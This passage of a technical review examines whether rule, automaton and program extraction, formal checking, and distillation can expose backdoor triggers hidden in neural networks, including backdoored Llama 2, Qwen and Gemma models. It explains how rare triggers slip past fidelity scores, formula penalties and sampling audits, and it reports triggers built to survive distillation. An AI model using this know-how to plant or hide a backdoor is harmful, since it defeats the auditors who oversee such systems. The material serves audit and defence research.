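Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for control software, and check them with an existing model checker, Kind2. A model checker tries to prove that a property holds for every possible input, which here means strings of any length. It can prove that two programs accept the same strings, or that one accepts every string the other does. If the property is false, it can return a string for which it fails.

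This could help with the bracket networks of Li and colleagues, where a nesting rule and a counting rule gave the same answers on familiar test data. Written as C-RASP programs, the two rules differ only in the condition on `broken`, and a checker would return a string such as `)(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. The checker can't determine which rule a given network follows, but an auditor could find out by running that string through the network once.

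No algorithm can decide every question about C-RASP programs, so a checker may run forever on some of them. Jiang and colleagues set a limit of five minutes. In one experiment, a search procedure tried to find a small program equivalent to a reference program. After each failed attempt, it added the counterexample from Kind2 to its data for the next one. It succeeded on 15 of 18 languages. For nested brackets, learning from 1,000 labeled examples alone produced a program that was 99.5 percent accurate on test strings. With the checker, the search took 21 rounds and about 70 seconds to find a provably correct one.

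These programs came from examples or reference programs, not from a network's weights. Huang and colleagues provide a possible link by proving that a restricted form of D-RASP with rounded numbers can express exactly what C-RASP can. An auditor might therefore decompile a transformer, convert the result to C-RASP and prove that the converted program never approves a forbidden input. The proof would apply only to the program, so the network could still approve forbidden inputs where the two disagree, and a match threshold of 90 percent allows many disagreements.

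### Formulas that outdo their networks

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez Gonzalez and colleagues applied it to the inside of trained networks. The networks predicted how simulated objects affect one another, and were trained to pass as little information as possible between objects. Fitting formulas to these internal messages recovered known force laws. On a simulation of dark matter, the method produced a new formula that predicted unfamiliar data better than the network it came from. Cranmer later published PySR (2023), a general tool for symbolic regression. Michaud and colleagues describe MIPS as an extension of symbolic regression from formulas to programs with loops.

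A formula that is more accurate than the network it came from is the best possible outcome for a physicist, but it hides the network's faults from an auditor. For example, the exact rules extracted from Aytekin's squaring network revealed negative outputs near zero and large errors outside the training range. A formula search on the same network's outputs would very likely return x², which has neither fault and gives no sign that the network does.

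Formula searches usually also charge for length, which works against rare behavior even when the data are complete. Write a, b and c for the first three features of the 20-feature example, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The 2-of-3 rule is then

ab + ac + bc − 2abc

which equals 1 when at least two of the three are on and 0 otherwise. To add the trigger, the formula needs one more term, a product of twenty factors that equals 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. Averaged over all 1,048,576 inputs, this term lowers the squared error by 1/1,048,576. If the search charges a penalty λ for each factor, the term is worth keeping only if

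20λ < 1/1,048,576

so λ has to be below about 0.00000005. With any larger penalty, the search drops the trigger even though it has seen the trigger and could describe it perfectly.

### Rules for features of a language model

The transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled are much smaller and simpler than a language model, and the researchers consider it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model. Work on larger networks therefore tries to describe parts of them. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) split the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small into recurring features and looked for rules that predict when a feature is active. For instance, one feature in the first layer is active at the word "then" if "If" came earlier. About 100 such rules describe most of the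 features well, though the fit is worse in later layers.

Some rules suppress a feature. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses unless the word "twitter" appears in the text, because that word draws attention away. More than a quarter of the features have rules like this, even in the first layer. The usual method of reading the texts where a feature is most active can easily miss these rules, because those texts typically don't contain the suppressing word. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues found the rules in the weights, then confirmed that adding the suppressing word to ordinary texts reduced the feature's activity.

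It is encouraging that the weights can reveal a rare word that switches something off, because this is a small-scale version of what an auditor is looking for. But finding such a rule can depend on how candidate rules are ranked, and Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues rank them in two ways. The first uses only the size of the weights, regardless of how often a word occurs. The second measures each rule's influence on a small set of texts, where a rule for a word that never appears has no influence. The second ranking captures more of a feature's activity with fewer rules, so anyone who wants a short description would probably choose it. The evaluation also covers only features that were active in at least 100 of 50,000 text sequences. A feature that responds to a one-in-a-million trigger would almost certainly be excluded.

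### Programs written by a language model

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied the largest networks in this line of work. They used a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, to write Python replacements for attention heads in four models, from GPT-2 small with 144 heads to Llama-3B with 672. For each head, they recorded which earlier words it attends to in a collection of simple children's stories. They gave the language model a summary of the strongest 2.5 percent of these links, and it wrote a function to predict the head's attention from the text alone. They then showed it the best and worst results and let it revise the function once. All 1,664 programs cost about $150 in total.

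The score compares the real attention weights A with the predicted weights Â:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

The overlap score is 1 if a program matches a head perfectly and 0 if the two never attend to the same word. In the three models that read text from left to right, the best program for each head had an average overlap of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. (The paper's text and appendix give different averages for the two smaller models.) For nearly 96 percent of heads in GPT-2, the best program was one written for a different head, which suggests that the good programs capture common attention patterns more than the details of any one head.

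One very common habit is attending to the first word of the text. Hayes and colleagues mention that heads of this type in Llama-3B "occasionally implement some other function". The overlap score is almost blind to such exceptions. If a head attends to the first word except in a share p of cases, a program that always picks the first word scores

(1 − p) / (1 + p)

The score is 0.98 when p is 1 percent and 0.999998 when p is one in a million. A head with a trigger hidden behind this behavior would look like one of the best-explained heads in the model.

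Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent. Replacing only 5 to 10 percent of them with programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000 percent, so the right programs clearly capture something about what the heads do. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models lost little accuracy with 30 to 40 percent of their heads replaced. But removing the same heads altogether did about as little harm until half were gone in GPT-2, and until a third were gone in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The accuracy results are therefore weak evidence that a program is faithful to the head it replaces.

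Even programs that fit well replace only a head's choice of which words to attend to. The network's original weights still determine what the head does with those words and everything the feedforward layers do. A trigger in those weights would keep working in the partly rewritten model, and reading the Python code would not reveal it.

### Language models that read the weights

In their stroke-model audit, Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra a model's predictions but not its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (November 2026), by a different group, reports that the same language model can work on weights directly, an ability the group named weight-space programming. The group reported that GPT-6 Astra identified which game a small network had learned to play and repaired a faulty control network by editing 3.5 percent of its weights.

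That paper tested how much of this comes from actually reading the weights. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image networks as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks, and asked which data set each had been trained on. A correct answer may not show that Claude read the weights, because a network that takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and has ten outputs looks like a CIFAR-10 network from its shape alone. The paper therefore compared Claude's specific statements with the actual weights, and found that Claude recovers some real structure.

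This work is still some way from producing a surrogate, though code seems to be the easier medium for a language model. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that models could write a game strategy as code before they could write it as weights. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a benchmark for the same skill, lets a language model run the network at most 50 times. On the 20-feature example, a set of 50 random runs would hit the trigger about once in 21,000 tries, so the model would have to find the trigger in the weights. That example makes the search easier because a single hidden unit encodes all twenty values. Identifying a data set or a game does not show whether a language model could also find a trigger that training has spread over thousands of weights, which is much harder.

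## Can a search for disagreements recover the rare behavior?

Most of the extraction methods so far fit a surrogate to sampled inputs and stop once the fit looks good. Another approach keeps searching for counterexamples, inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree, and revises the surrogate whenever it finds one. These searches have found errors in networks that scored 100 percent on their test data, which is the best evidence yet that extraction can reveal what testing misses. But those errors were probably much easier to find than a well-chosen trigger would be.

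### Angluin's L* algorithm

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown finite automaton from two kinds of query. A *membership query* tests whether the automaton accepts a given string. An *equivalence query* tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and returns a counterexample if it isn't.

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) illustrates L* with an unknown automaton that accepts a string of a's and b's if both letters occur an even number of times. L* keeps a table with a row for each string it has tried and a column for each ending it adds to those strings. If two rows differ, the automaton accepts one string and rejects the other when some ending is added to both, so the two strings must lead to different states.

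At first the only column is for adding nothing. The empty string gets a "yes", because zero is even, while "a" and "b" both get a "no". L* therefore proposes an automaton with two states, which treats "a" and "b" alike and wrongly rejects "bb". Given "bb" as a counterexample, L* adds a column for the ending "b", which separates the two strings, because "bb" is accepted and "ab" is not. The next proposal has three states and wrongly accepts "aba". Adding a column for the ending "a" produces four different rows:

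| String | Add nothing | Add b | Add a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no |
| a | no | no | yes |
| b | no | yes | no |
| ab | no | no | no |

The automaton with these four states is correct, so the next equivalence query ends the process. If all the answers are right, L* always finds the smallest correct automaton, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states.

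In the 20-feature example, the hard part is carrying out the equivalence check. If each input is treated as a string of 20 symbols and L* has proposed an automaton for the 2-of-3 rule, an exact check would have to return the trigger, because it is the only counterexample. The corrected automaton needs only 18 more states.

### Comparing the automaton with a map of hidden states

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) applied L* to trained recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Exact equivalence checks are probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues approximated them using the network's hidden state.

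Like older methods, they divide the hidden states into regions to get an automaton, but they use this cruder automaton only as a map of the network. The search then explores the map and the proposed automaton side by side, starting from the empty string and adding one symbol at a time. It looks for two kinds of conflict:

- The network and the proposed automaton give different answers for a string. The string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to revise the automaton.
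- Two strings fall in the same region of the map but lead to different states of the automaton. Either the map or the automaton must be wrong.

The search settles the second kind of conflict by querying the network. Suppose the task is to recognize balanced brackets, and the strings "(" and "((" share a region although the automaton puts them in different states. Adding ")" to each gives "()", which the automaton accepts, and "(()", which it rejects. If the network also accepts the first and rejects the second, the map is too coarse and the search splits the region. If the network classifies either string differently from the automaton, that string is a counterexample.

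Every counterexample is genuine because it is labeled with the network's output. Each split normally adds one region, which keeps the map small. The first split, however, cuts the space along ten dimensions at once, making up to 1,024 regions, because a search with a very coarse map may stop too early at a small but wrong automaton.

### Errors behind perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues trained two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, to recognize balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. Both classified all of their roughly 45,000 training strings correctly. The researchers then ran L* on each network for 400 seconds, answering equivalence queries either with the hidden-state search or with random strings.

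| | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with network, hidden-state search | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Agreement with network, random strings | 87.12% | 94.19% |
| Deepest nesting covered, hidden-state search | 8 | 8 |
| Deepest nesting covered, random strings | 2 | 3 |

Each proposed automaton handled brackets up to some depth, and each counterexample typically raised that depth by one level. Random strings rarely contain deep nesting. The shortest string with four levels is "(((())))", and a random string of eight symbols from this 28-symbol alphabet matches it about once in 378 billion tries. Longer strings with letters between the brackets can also reach four levels, but they are rare too. The hidden-state search builds such strings symbol by symbol, and it found ten counterexamples on the GRU, each within 11 seconds.

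The agreement figures come from the networks' training strings, where deep nesting is common, so they are weak evidence of fidelity on rare inputs. One of the GRU's last counterexamples is better evidence. It is a string of deeply nested, unbalanced brackets that the network wrongly accepts. Random sampling found no such string.

An LSTM had learned to recognize simple email addresses with 100 percent accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within about five seconds, the search found that the network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. It soon also found "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random sampling ran for 400 seconds and found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied at the start.

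A perfect fidelity score was misleading for another network. This network had learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with any letters in between, and it also scored 100 percent on training and test data. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the automaton for exactly this rule. This surrogate matched the network on every training and test string, so an auditor relying on fidelity would have stopped there. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network also accepts "aca11", whose only digit is 1.

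### When the search stops too soon, or never stops

The search ends when the map and the proposed automaton agree. Weiss and colleagues point out that this does not prove the automaton is equivalent to the network, since both models may be wrong in the same way. In 36 of 54 tests on networks trained on randomly generated automata, the search ended with exactly the automaton behind the training data. In one test, however, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. That automaton and two others from similar networks agreed with their networks on an average of about 93 percent of ten-symbol strings. If the other two were nearly perfect, the poor match agreed on only about 79 percent.

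Adriaensen and Maene (2024) provide a clearer case in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, which applies the same kind of search to small one-layer transformers. A transformer does not carry a hidden state from symbol to symbol, so they used its internal activity just before the output. On parity, two of the three searches arrived at the textbook automaton within a quarter of a second. But the transformers had learned parity only for short strings. Near the end of strings of 100 symbols, the extracted automata agreed with them only 49.6 percent of the time. The search had covered short strings, where the automaton matched the transformers.

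Extraction can also fail to finish. L* assumes that a small automaton exists, and if the network has learned something more complicated, the search keeps finding counterexamples. When time runs out, the method returns its latest automaton, whose quality varies widely. The one for the digit network had 118 states and matched the network on all its training strings, while the one for the email network had 134 states and was barely better than chance. An auditor would still have learned about "25.net", so the search can be worth running even if the surrogate is useless.

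### Why hidden states help, and when they would not

A network's output reveals nothing about a trigger until the whole trigger is present. In the 20-feature example, an input that matches the trigger in 19 features produces the same "refuse" as an input that matches in none. But the total of the hidden unit that detects the trigger does vary with partial matches, because it is 0.5 minus the number of features that don't match. An auditor could start from any input, switch one feature at a time, and keep each change that raises this total. This would find the trigger in 21 runs, whereas trying random inputs would take hundreds of thousands.

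However, the auditor would have to know which unit to watch, and a trained network may not have a single unit with such a convenient signal. Weiss and colleagues' search uses the hidden state only to decide which strings to treat as the same, so it doesn't look for such a unit.

The recurrent network described earlier reads the 20 features in order and tracks whether they match the trigger so far. If the map puts the matching strings in their own region at every step, the search can follow them to the full trigger in 40 runs, trying two values at each of the 20 steps. If the map puts a matching string in the same region as an ordinary refused one, the search continues only from whichever string reached the region first, and will probably miss the trigger.

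The rule for splitting regions makes this outcome likely. The search splits a region only when the automaton has put two strings from that region in different states. An automaton for the 2-of-3 rule puts all strings that are certain to be refused in one state, whether or not they match the trigger so far. Nothing then prompts a split, so nothing directs the search to follow the matching strings. The large first split might separate them from the others, but only by chance.

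The errors that Weiss and colleagues found did not pose this problem because they were mostly short strings, which the search reaches first, and they came in groups of similar ones. The digit network also accepted "blw11", "drxr11" and "elrs11", so the search could find any of several errors, but a planted trigger could be a single long string. None of these experiments included a planted trigger, so they show only that the search finds accidental errors.

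### Replacing the check with a statistical guarantee

Another way to answer an equivalence query is to draw random inputs and accept the surrogate if it disagrees with the network on none of them, or on few enough. This requires no access to the hidden state. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains that this guarantees approximate accuracy under the sampling distribution, whereas exact equivalence queries would identify the automaton completely. The guarantee is another form of the 3/n rule, with a few extra samples to allow for repeated checks.

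*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to extract automata that can store a number and compare later ones with it, for instance to recognize a series of rising prices. Each check uses 600 fresh samples, and a surrogate is accepted if it disagrees with the network on at most 30 of them. This gives 95 percent confidence that an accepted surrogate agrees with the network on at least 90 percent of inputs. Accepted surrogates did much better, with a median agreement of 99.6 percent, but the guarantee would still allow a surrogate to miss a trigger entirely if it appears in less than a tenth of the inputs.

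The surrogates, automata with only two to six states, also helped find errors. For each sample on which surrogate and network agreed, an exact checker looked for a small change that would flip the surrogate's answer, and Hong and colleagues then tried that change on the network. In 142 of 190 runs, they found a change that flipped the network's answer too. But 1,837 changes were false leads that flipped only the surrogate's answer. This kind of search stays close to ordinary inputs, so it is better suited to triggers that make small changes to an input than to triggers unlike anything in the data.

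A sampling check can also miss an entire class of inputs if the surrogate's format excludes them. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract grammars for nested structures such as brackets. The algorithm they build on records "no" for any unbalanced string without running the network, because no grammar of this type could accept one. This procedure extracted exactly the right grammar, with two rules, from a transformer trained on balanced brackets.

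da Silva and Yovine then added a step that runs the network on the unbalanced strings as well. The transformer accepted 33 of the first 78. When they let the learner use these answers, it asked about many more, and the transformer accepted unbalanced strings in 9,535 of 12,001 queries. The grammar could not record any of this, since it can describe only balanced strings. The evidence appears in a separate list of examples and in a larger automaton with 53 states. An auditor who read only the two-rule grammar would have had a correct description of how the network treats balanced strings and no hint that it accepts most of the unbalanced strings in the test.

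Extraction from transformers sometimes adds another approximation. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) first train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extract an automaton from the recurrent network. If the recurrent network failed to copy a trigger, even a perfect equivalence check between it and the automaton would not find that trigger.

### Exact checks with solvers

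A solver can check whether two models are truly equivalent. It takes both models as equations and inequalities, along with the condition that their outputs differ, and searches for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the models are equivalent on every allowed input, including any trigger.

Searching for disagreements works well with L*-style learning when the network is simple enough. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) describes an earlier method for networks whose weights and unit outputs take only two values. The method builds a decision diagram, a compact relative of a decision tree, and uses a solver to answer the equivalence queries. Such a method cannot stop while the diagram is missing a trigger within the chosen set of inputs.

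Ordinary networks are much harder. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of networks using the solver Z3 on a laptop, with a limit of ten minutes. Z3 took two minutes to find an image that two digit classifiers, with about 159,000 and 199,000 parameters, classify differently. Proving that two networks always agree was far harder. Z3 needed three minutes to prove that two networks with fewer than 500 parameters each always choose the same class, although there were only 1,024 possible inputs, each ten bits long. After the researchers changed two of the 7,960 weights in a digit classifier, Z3 could not determine within ten minutes whether the new version was equivalent to the old one.

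An auditor looking for a trigger needs to find a counterexample, which is faster than proving that none exists. But the digit classifiers had been trained separately and probably disagreed on a great many images, which would have made counterexamples easier to find. If a surrogate and a network differ on only one input, finding it may take almost as long as proving that there is none. Newer solvers may handle larger networks than Z3 did in 2022, but the worst case is still exponential.

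One response is to run the solver only on the surrogate. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) does this for trees with roughly 1,800 to 4,200 internal nodes, extracted from networks that control groups of agents. The evidence that the trees match the networks is a fidelity score on 20,000 held-out examples. Even with a perfect score, a tree and its network could still disagree on 0.015 percent of such inputs, and a proof about the tree does not cover those disagreements.

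Another approach is to train networks that are easy to check. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) uses small circuits with at most 12 hidden units to learn relations in families and graphs, such as whether one person is another's sister. A checker extracts a logical formula from each circuit and tries to prove that both the circuit and the intended rule match the formula on every allowed input, with no limit on the size of the family or graph. It succeeded in 96 of 140 attempts. On the sister relation, six of ten circuits made no errors on validation or test data, but the checker proved only one of the ten correct. It found counterexamples for three and reached no verdict on the other six. In a separate comparison, adding counterexamples to the training data helped more circuits pass.

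*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applies solvers to *circuits*, the parts of a transformer that carry out one task. In one test, a short program for choosing the right closing quotation mark agreed with a circuit on every example in a data set. A solver then found a three-symbol input outside the data set (an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark) for which the program chose a double quotation mark and the circuit chose a single one. The solver worked on a small network that stood in for the circuit, but the circuit itself gave the same answer as that network on this input.

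Somani's direct checks covered a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task. For a network the size of GPT-2 small, Somani first looked for a small circuit that reproduced the correct choice of closing bracket. The first circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second attempt with twice as many prompts reached 255 of 256. The circuit that finally got all 512 new prompts right included all 144 of the network's attention heads, so it simplified the network very little.

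For quotation marks, Somani therefore rebuilt part of the network, replacing an attention head with a short program and retraining the weights that connect it to the rest. A solver proved the resulting circuit correct on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. The proof does not cover other prompts or the original network. When Somani switched off the two attention heads that seemed responsible for the choice, the original network still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another route to the answer outside those heads. A trigger could also use such a route, and a proof about one circuit would not rule that out.

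## Do planted triggers survive distillation?

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can test whether a copy of the network still responds to it. The most direct experiments distill a backdoored language model (the teacher) into a clean one (the student). The student is another network, not a readable surrogate, but like most surrogates it learns from the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs. Students usually don't learn the trigger, although there are important exceptions.

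### Six backdoored teachers

Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, normally refuses harmful requests. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) uses six versions of the model in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each version complies with harmful requests more often when the prompt contains its trigger.

De Muri and colleagues distilled each version into a clean Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. They gave the teachers and students 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the share of answers judged harmful.

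| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher, no trigger | Teacher, trigger | Student, no trigger | Student, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | one rare word | 2.7% | 23.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| MTBA | any one of three words | 5.0% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | three words together | 5.3% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Sleeper | a phrase giving the year | 4.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| VPI | mention of a topic | 3.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
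| RLHF-p | a word at the end of the prompt | 12.7% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

The trigger raised the share of harmful answers in only three of the six students, and by at most 3 percentage points (nine answers in 300). An increase that small could come from a remnant of the backdoor or from chance.

The sixth teacher is the most convincing case, because the other five had fairly weak backdoors to begin with. The response to the trigger fell from 93 percent in this teacher to 2 percent in its student. The student did lose general ability, as its teacher had. The teacher scored 0.38 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 0.46 for the unmodified model, and the student also scored 0.38 after distillation. The other five students, trained on the same instructions, stayed at 0.45 or 0.46.

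De Muri and colleagues attribute the losses to the choice of trigger words, which appear in about 1 percent of the Alpaca instructions or not at all. The student's training data therefore contains almost no examples of how the teacher responds to the trigger, just as TREPAN's samples almost never include the trigger in the 20-feature example. De Muri and colleagues also designed backdoors to survive distillation, and these transferred with success rates of up to about 60 percent in the students.

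### Copying text or copying probabilities

Ordinary triggers can sometimes survive too, depending on what the student learns from. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A student can train on text sampled from the teacher, which records only the tokens that the teacher happened to pick. Or it can train to match the teacher's probabilities by minimizing

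Σ_w p_teacher(w) · log( p_teacher(w) / p_student(w) )

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens w. The total is zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher.

A model's output probabilities can contain traces of a backdoor that rarely show up in its sampled text. Suppose a backdoor has raised the chance that an ordinary answer starts with "Sorry" from 0.0001 to 0.001. About three of 3,000 sampled answers would start with "Sorry", too few for a student to learn much from. A student trained to match the probabilities is trained on the tenfold increase at every prompt.

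Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two kinds of training. They trained teacher models from the Qwen and Gemma families to refuse harmless requests when a trigger was present, and the teachers did so at least 98.5 percent of the time. Students were trained on the teachers' answers to 3,000 general questions, none containing a planted trigger. The table gives the students' refusal rates on triggered requests for three ordinary triggers, a made-up word and two five-digit numbers.

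| Student | Teacher | Before distillation | After training on sampled answers | After matching probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5–1.5% | 1.5–2.5% | 10.5–17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0–1% | 0% | 6.5–11% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 4–5.5% | 2–2.5% | 41.5–46% |
| Gemma-2B | Gemma-4B | 2.5–6% | 1–1.5% | 17–27% |

Training the student on the teacher's sampled answers transferred essentially none of the backdoor. Training it to match the teacher's probabilities transferred part of the backdoor, and more of it when the two models were the same size. The effect was slight for the smallest student, because it also refused about 3 to 4 percent of requests without a trigger.

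De Muri and colleagues also had their students match probabilities, yet their ordinary triggers did not transfer. Weak backdoors in the teachers cannot fully explain this, since one of De Muri's teachers responded to its trigger 93 percent of the time. The results may differ because the triggered behaviors were different. A student can already refuse requests, but complying with a harmful one requires overriding its safety training. But the two experiments also used different models and data, and Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once.

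Whether a trigger appears to survive also depends on how researchers score the student. The teachers always refused with the same sentence, but a search for that sentence found it in none of the students' answers. The students still refused, but in different words, and only a language-model judge recognized these refusals. Some students gave the trigger as their reason. One declined to write a database query because the made-up word "BadMagic" was not valid in the query language, which an auditor could easily mistake for sensible input checking.

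### A clean student and a suspect teacher

If students tend to lose triggers, distillation could be used to clean a network. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) lists a 2021 method for this, neural attention distillation, whose stated purpose is "erasing backdoor triggers". But De Muri and colleagues note that Ge and others, also in 2021, designed triggers for image classifiers that survived distillation. Later results on language models follow the same pattern. Distillation removes many triggers that were not designed to survive it, but a defender rarely knows whether a network's trigger was. Mansurov and colleagues conclude that distillation is not a reliable barrier against hidden properties. Their results do suggest that training on sampled text is safer, provided neither the trigger nor the behavior it switches on appears in the samples.

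The same tendency makes a clean student poor evidence about its teacher. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a teacher has a backdoor. Suppose also that 95 percent of backdoored teachers, and all clean ones, produce clean students. After seeing a clean student, the auditor should lower the estimate to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 9.5 percent

so the test has changed almost nothing. If only 5 percent of backdoored teachers produced clean students, the estimate would fall to about 0.6 percent. The better distillation works as a cleaning method, the less a clean student reveals about the original network.

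Even this calculation is too optimistic for an auditor. De Muri and Mansurov could tell that a student was clean because they knew the trigger and tried it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot run that test on either the student or the teacher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students can also inherit traits that are not visible in their training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this effect *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favorite animal. According to Mansurov and colleagues, the effect requires the student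 and teacher to start from the same base model.

This seems to contradict the backdoor results, since the training examples don't show the trait in either case. One difference is that a love of cats is always present in the teacher and can slightly shift the numbers it generates throughout the data, whereas a backdoor should have little effect on data without the trigger.

Mansurov and colleagues tested whether exam knowledge and backdoors pass from teacher to student through number sequences. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B teacher on a set of science exam questions and had it generate the sequences. A smaller Qwen student trained on them improved from 50.0 to 56.3 percent on new exam questions. With a teacher not trained on the exam, the student fell to 47.4 percent. That teacher had received no extra training at all, so exam knowledge may not explain the whole difference. When the teachers had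 backdoors instead, students trained on their number sequences refused triggered requests no more often than before. Training students to match the teachers' probabilities on the same sequences did pass on some of the ordinary triggers, with refusal rates between 5.5 and 35 percent.

Subliminal learning also appears to be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Mansurov and colleagues got the exam result by training all the weights of a student smaller than its teacher. The two groups measured very different traits, and it is still unclear exactly when this kind of transfer happens.

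One of Nief's results is more worrying for an auditor because it shows that distillation can create hidden behavior as well as remove it. The researchers trained a student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, with an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in up to 97.9 percent of its answers about animals under the same instruction, but in only 0.9 percent under an instruction that called it Qwen. The opening instruction had become a trigger for the student's preference for wolves, although nobody had planted one, and an auditor who examined only the teacher would miss it.

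### From student networks to trees and programs

These results apply only partly to readable surrogates. The loss of the trigger carries over best, because a tree or formula fitted to a network's answers misses the trigger for the same reason a student model does.

Evidence that triggers survive distillation between language models is harder to apply to decision trees. A student language model can already recognize the words in a trigger and refuse a request, so a weak signal may be enough to connect the two. A decision tree is built from scratch and can respond to a trigger only if some part of it tests for that trigger. It also shares no starting weights with the network, and subliminal learning is thought to need them.

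Most query-based extraction records only the network's predicted class, so it resembles training on sampled text. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree was trained partly on the network's class probabilities, which is closer to the training that transferred ordinary triggers. A surrogate fitted to probabilities might therefore keep some trace of a trigger that one fitted to classes would lose, but this is a guess based on results from language models.

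Distillation experiments have no bearing on exact weight-based extraction, which involves no sampling.

### Planted triggers and readable surrogates

To settle whether readable surrogates keep planted triggers, researchers could plant a trigger in a network, extract a tree, rule list, automaton or program using ordinary data, and measure the surrogate's fidelity on triggered inputs. No published study appears to do this. A few come close, but they give the extraction method examples of the trigger.

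Fan and Si (2021), in *Text backdoor detection using an interpretable RNN abstract model*, planted backdoors in recurrent networks that classify text and extracted an automaton from each network. They used the automaton to explain individual decisions, then found the trigger words by comparing sentences that contained the trigger with normal ones. They report that this method detected backdoors effectively on four data sets. This result is good evidence that an automaton can represent a trigger and help people locate it, but it doesn't show whether an automaton built from normal sentences alone would contain the trigger.

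Decision trees have helped in a similar way with images. In *AntidoteRT*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers that misclassified any picture with a small white square in the corner. They ran test images, some with the square, through each network and recorded the values of the units just before the output. They then used a tree-learning algorithm to look for rules that separate the network's mistakes from its correct answers. A typical rule is "if these units are above certain values and those are below, the network will wrongly answer class 28". The rule that covers the most mistakes points to the class the attacker chose, and the system can use such rules to flag new images that carry the trigger.

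This works because a backdoored network makes few mistakes on clean images, so most of the errors in the test set come from the trigger. The method needs correct labels and some triggered images, although nobody has to know in advance which ones are triggered. The rules describe internal units, so a person reading them would not see that the trigger is a white square. Usman and colleagues use a separate technique to find the pixels responsible.

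Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, started from the linear formula to which a ReLU network reduces for any given input. If β_j is the coefficient of feature j in that formula and x_j the feature's value, then

φ_j = β_j · x_j

is the feature's contribution to the output. Høyheim and colleagues calculated these contributions for a network that labels internet traffic as harmless or malicious from 121 features. They had planted a backdoor that used the time-to-live value, a counter in each data packet. They sorted the traffic records into clusters with similar contributions and compared each cluster with the largest one. A trigger should show up as a small cluster in which one or two features contribute far more than usual, and a person then decides whether the pattern is suspicious.

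The method worked when 1 percent of the records contained the trigger, which is about 19,000 examples in a collection of 1.9 million. A single record, like the one trigger input in the 20-feature example, would not form a cluster.

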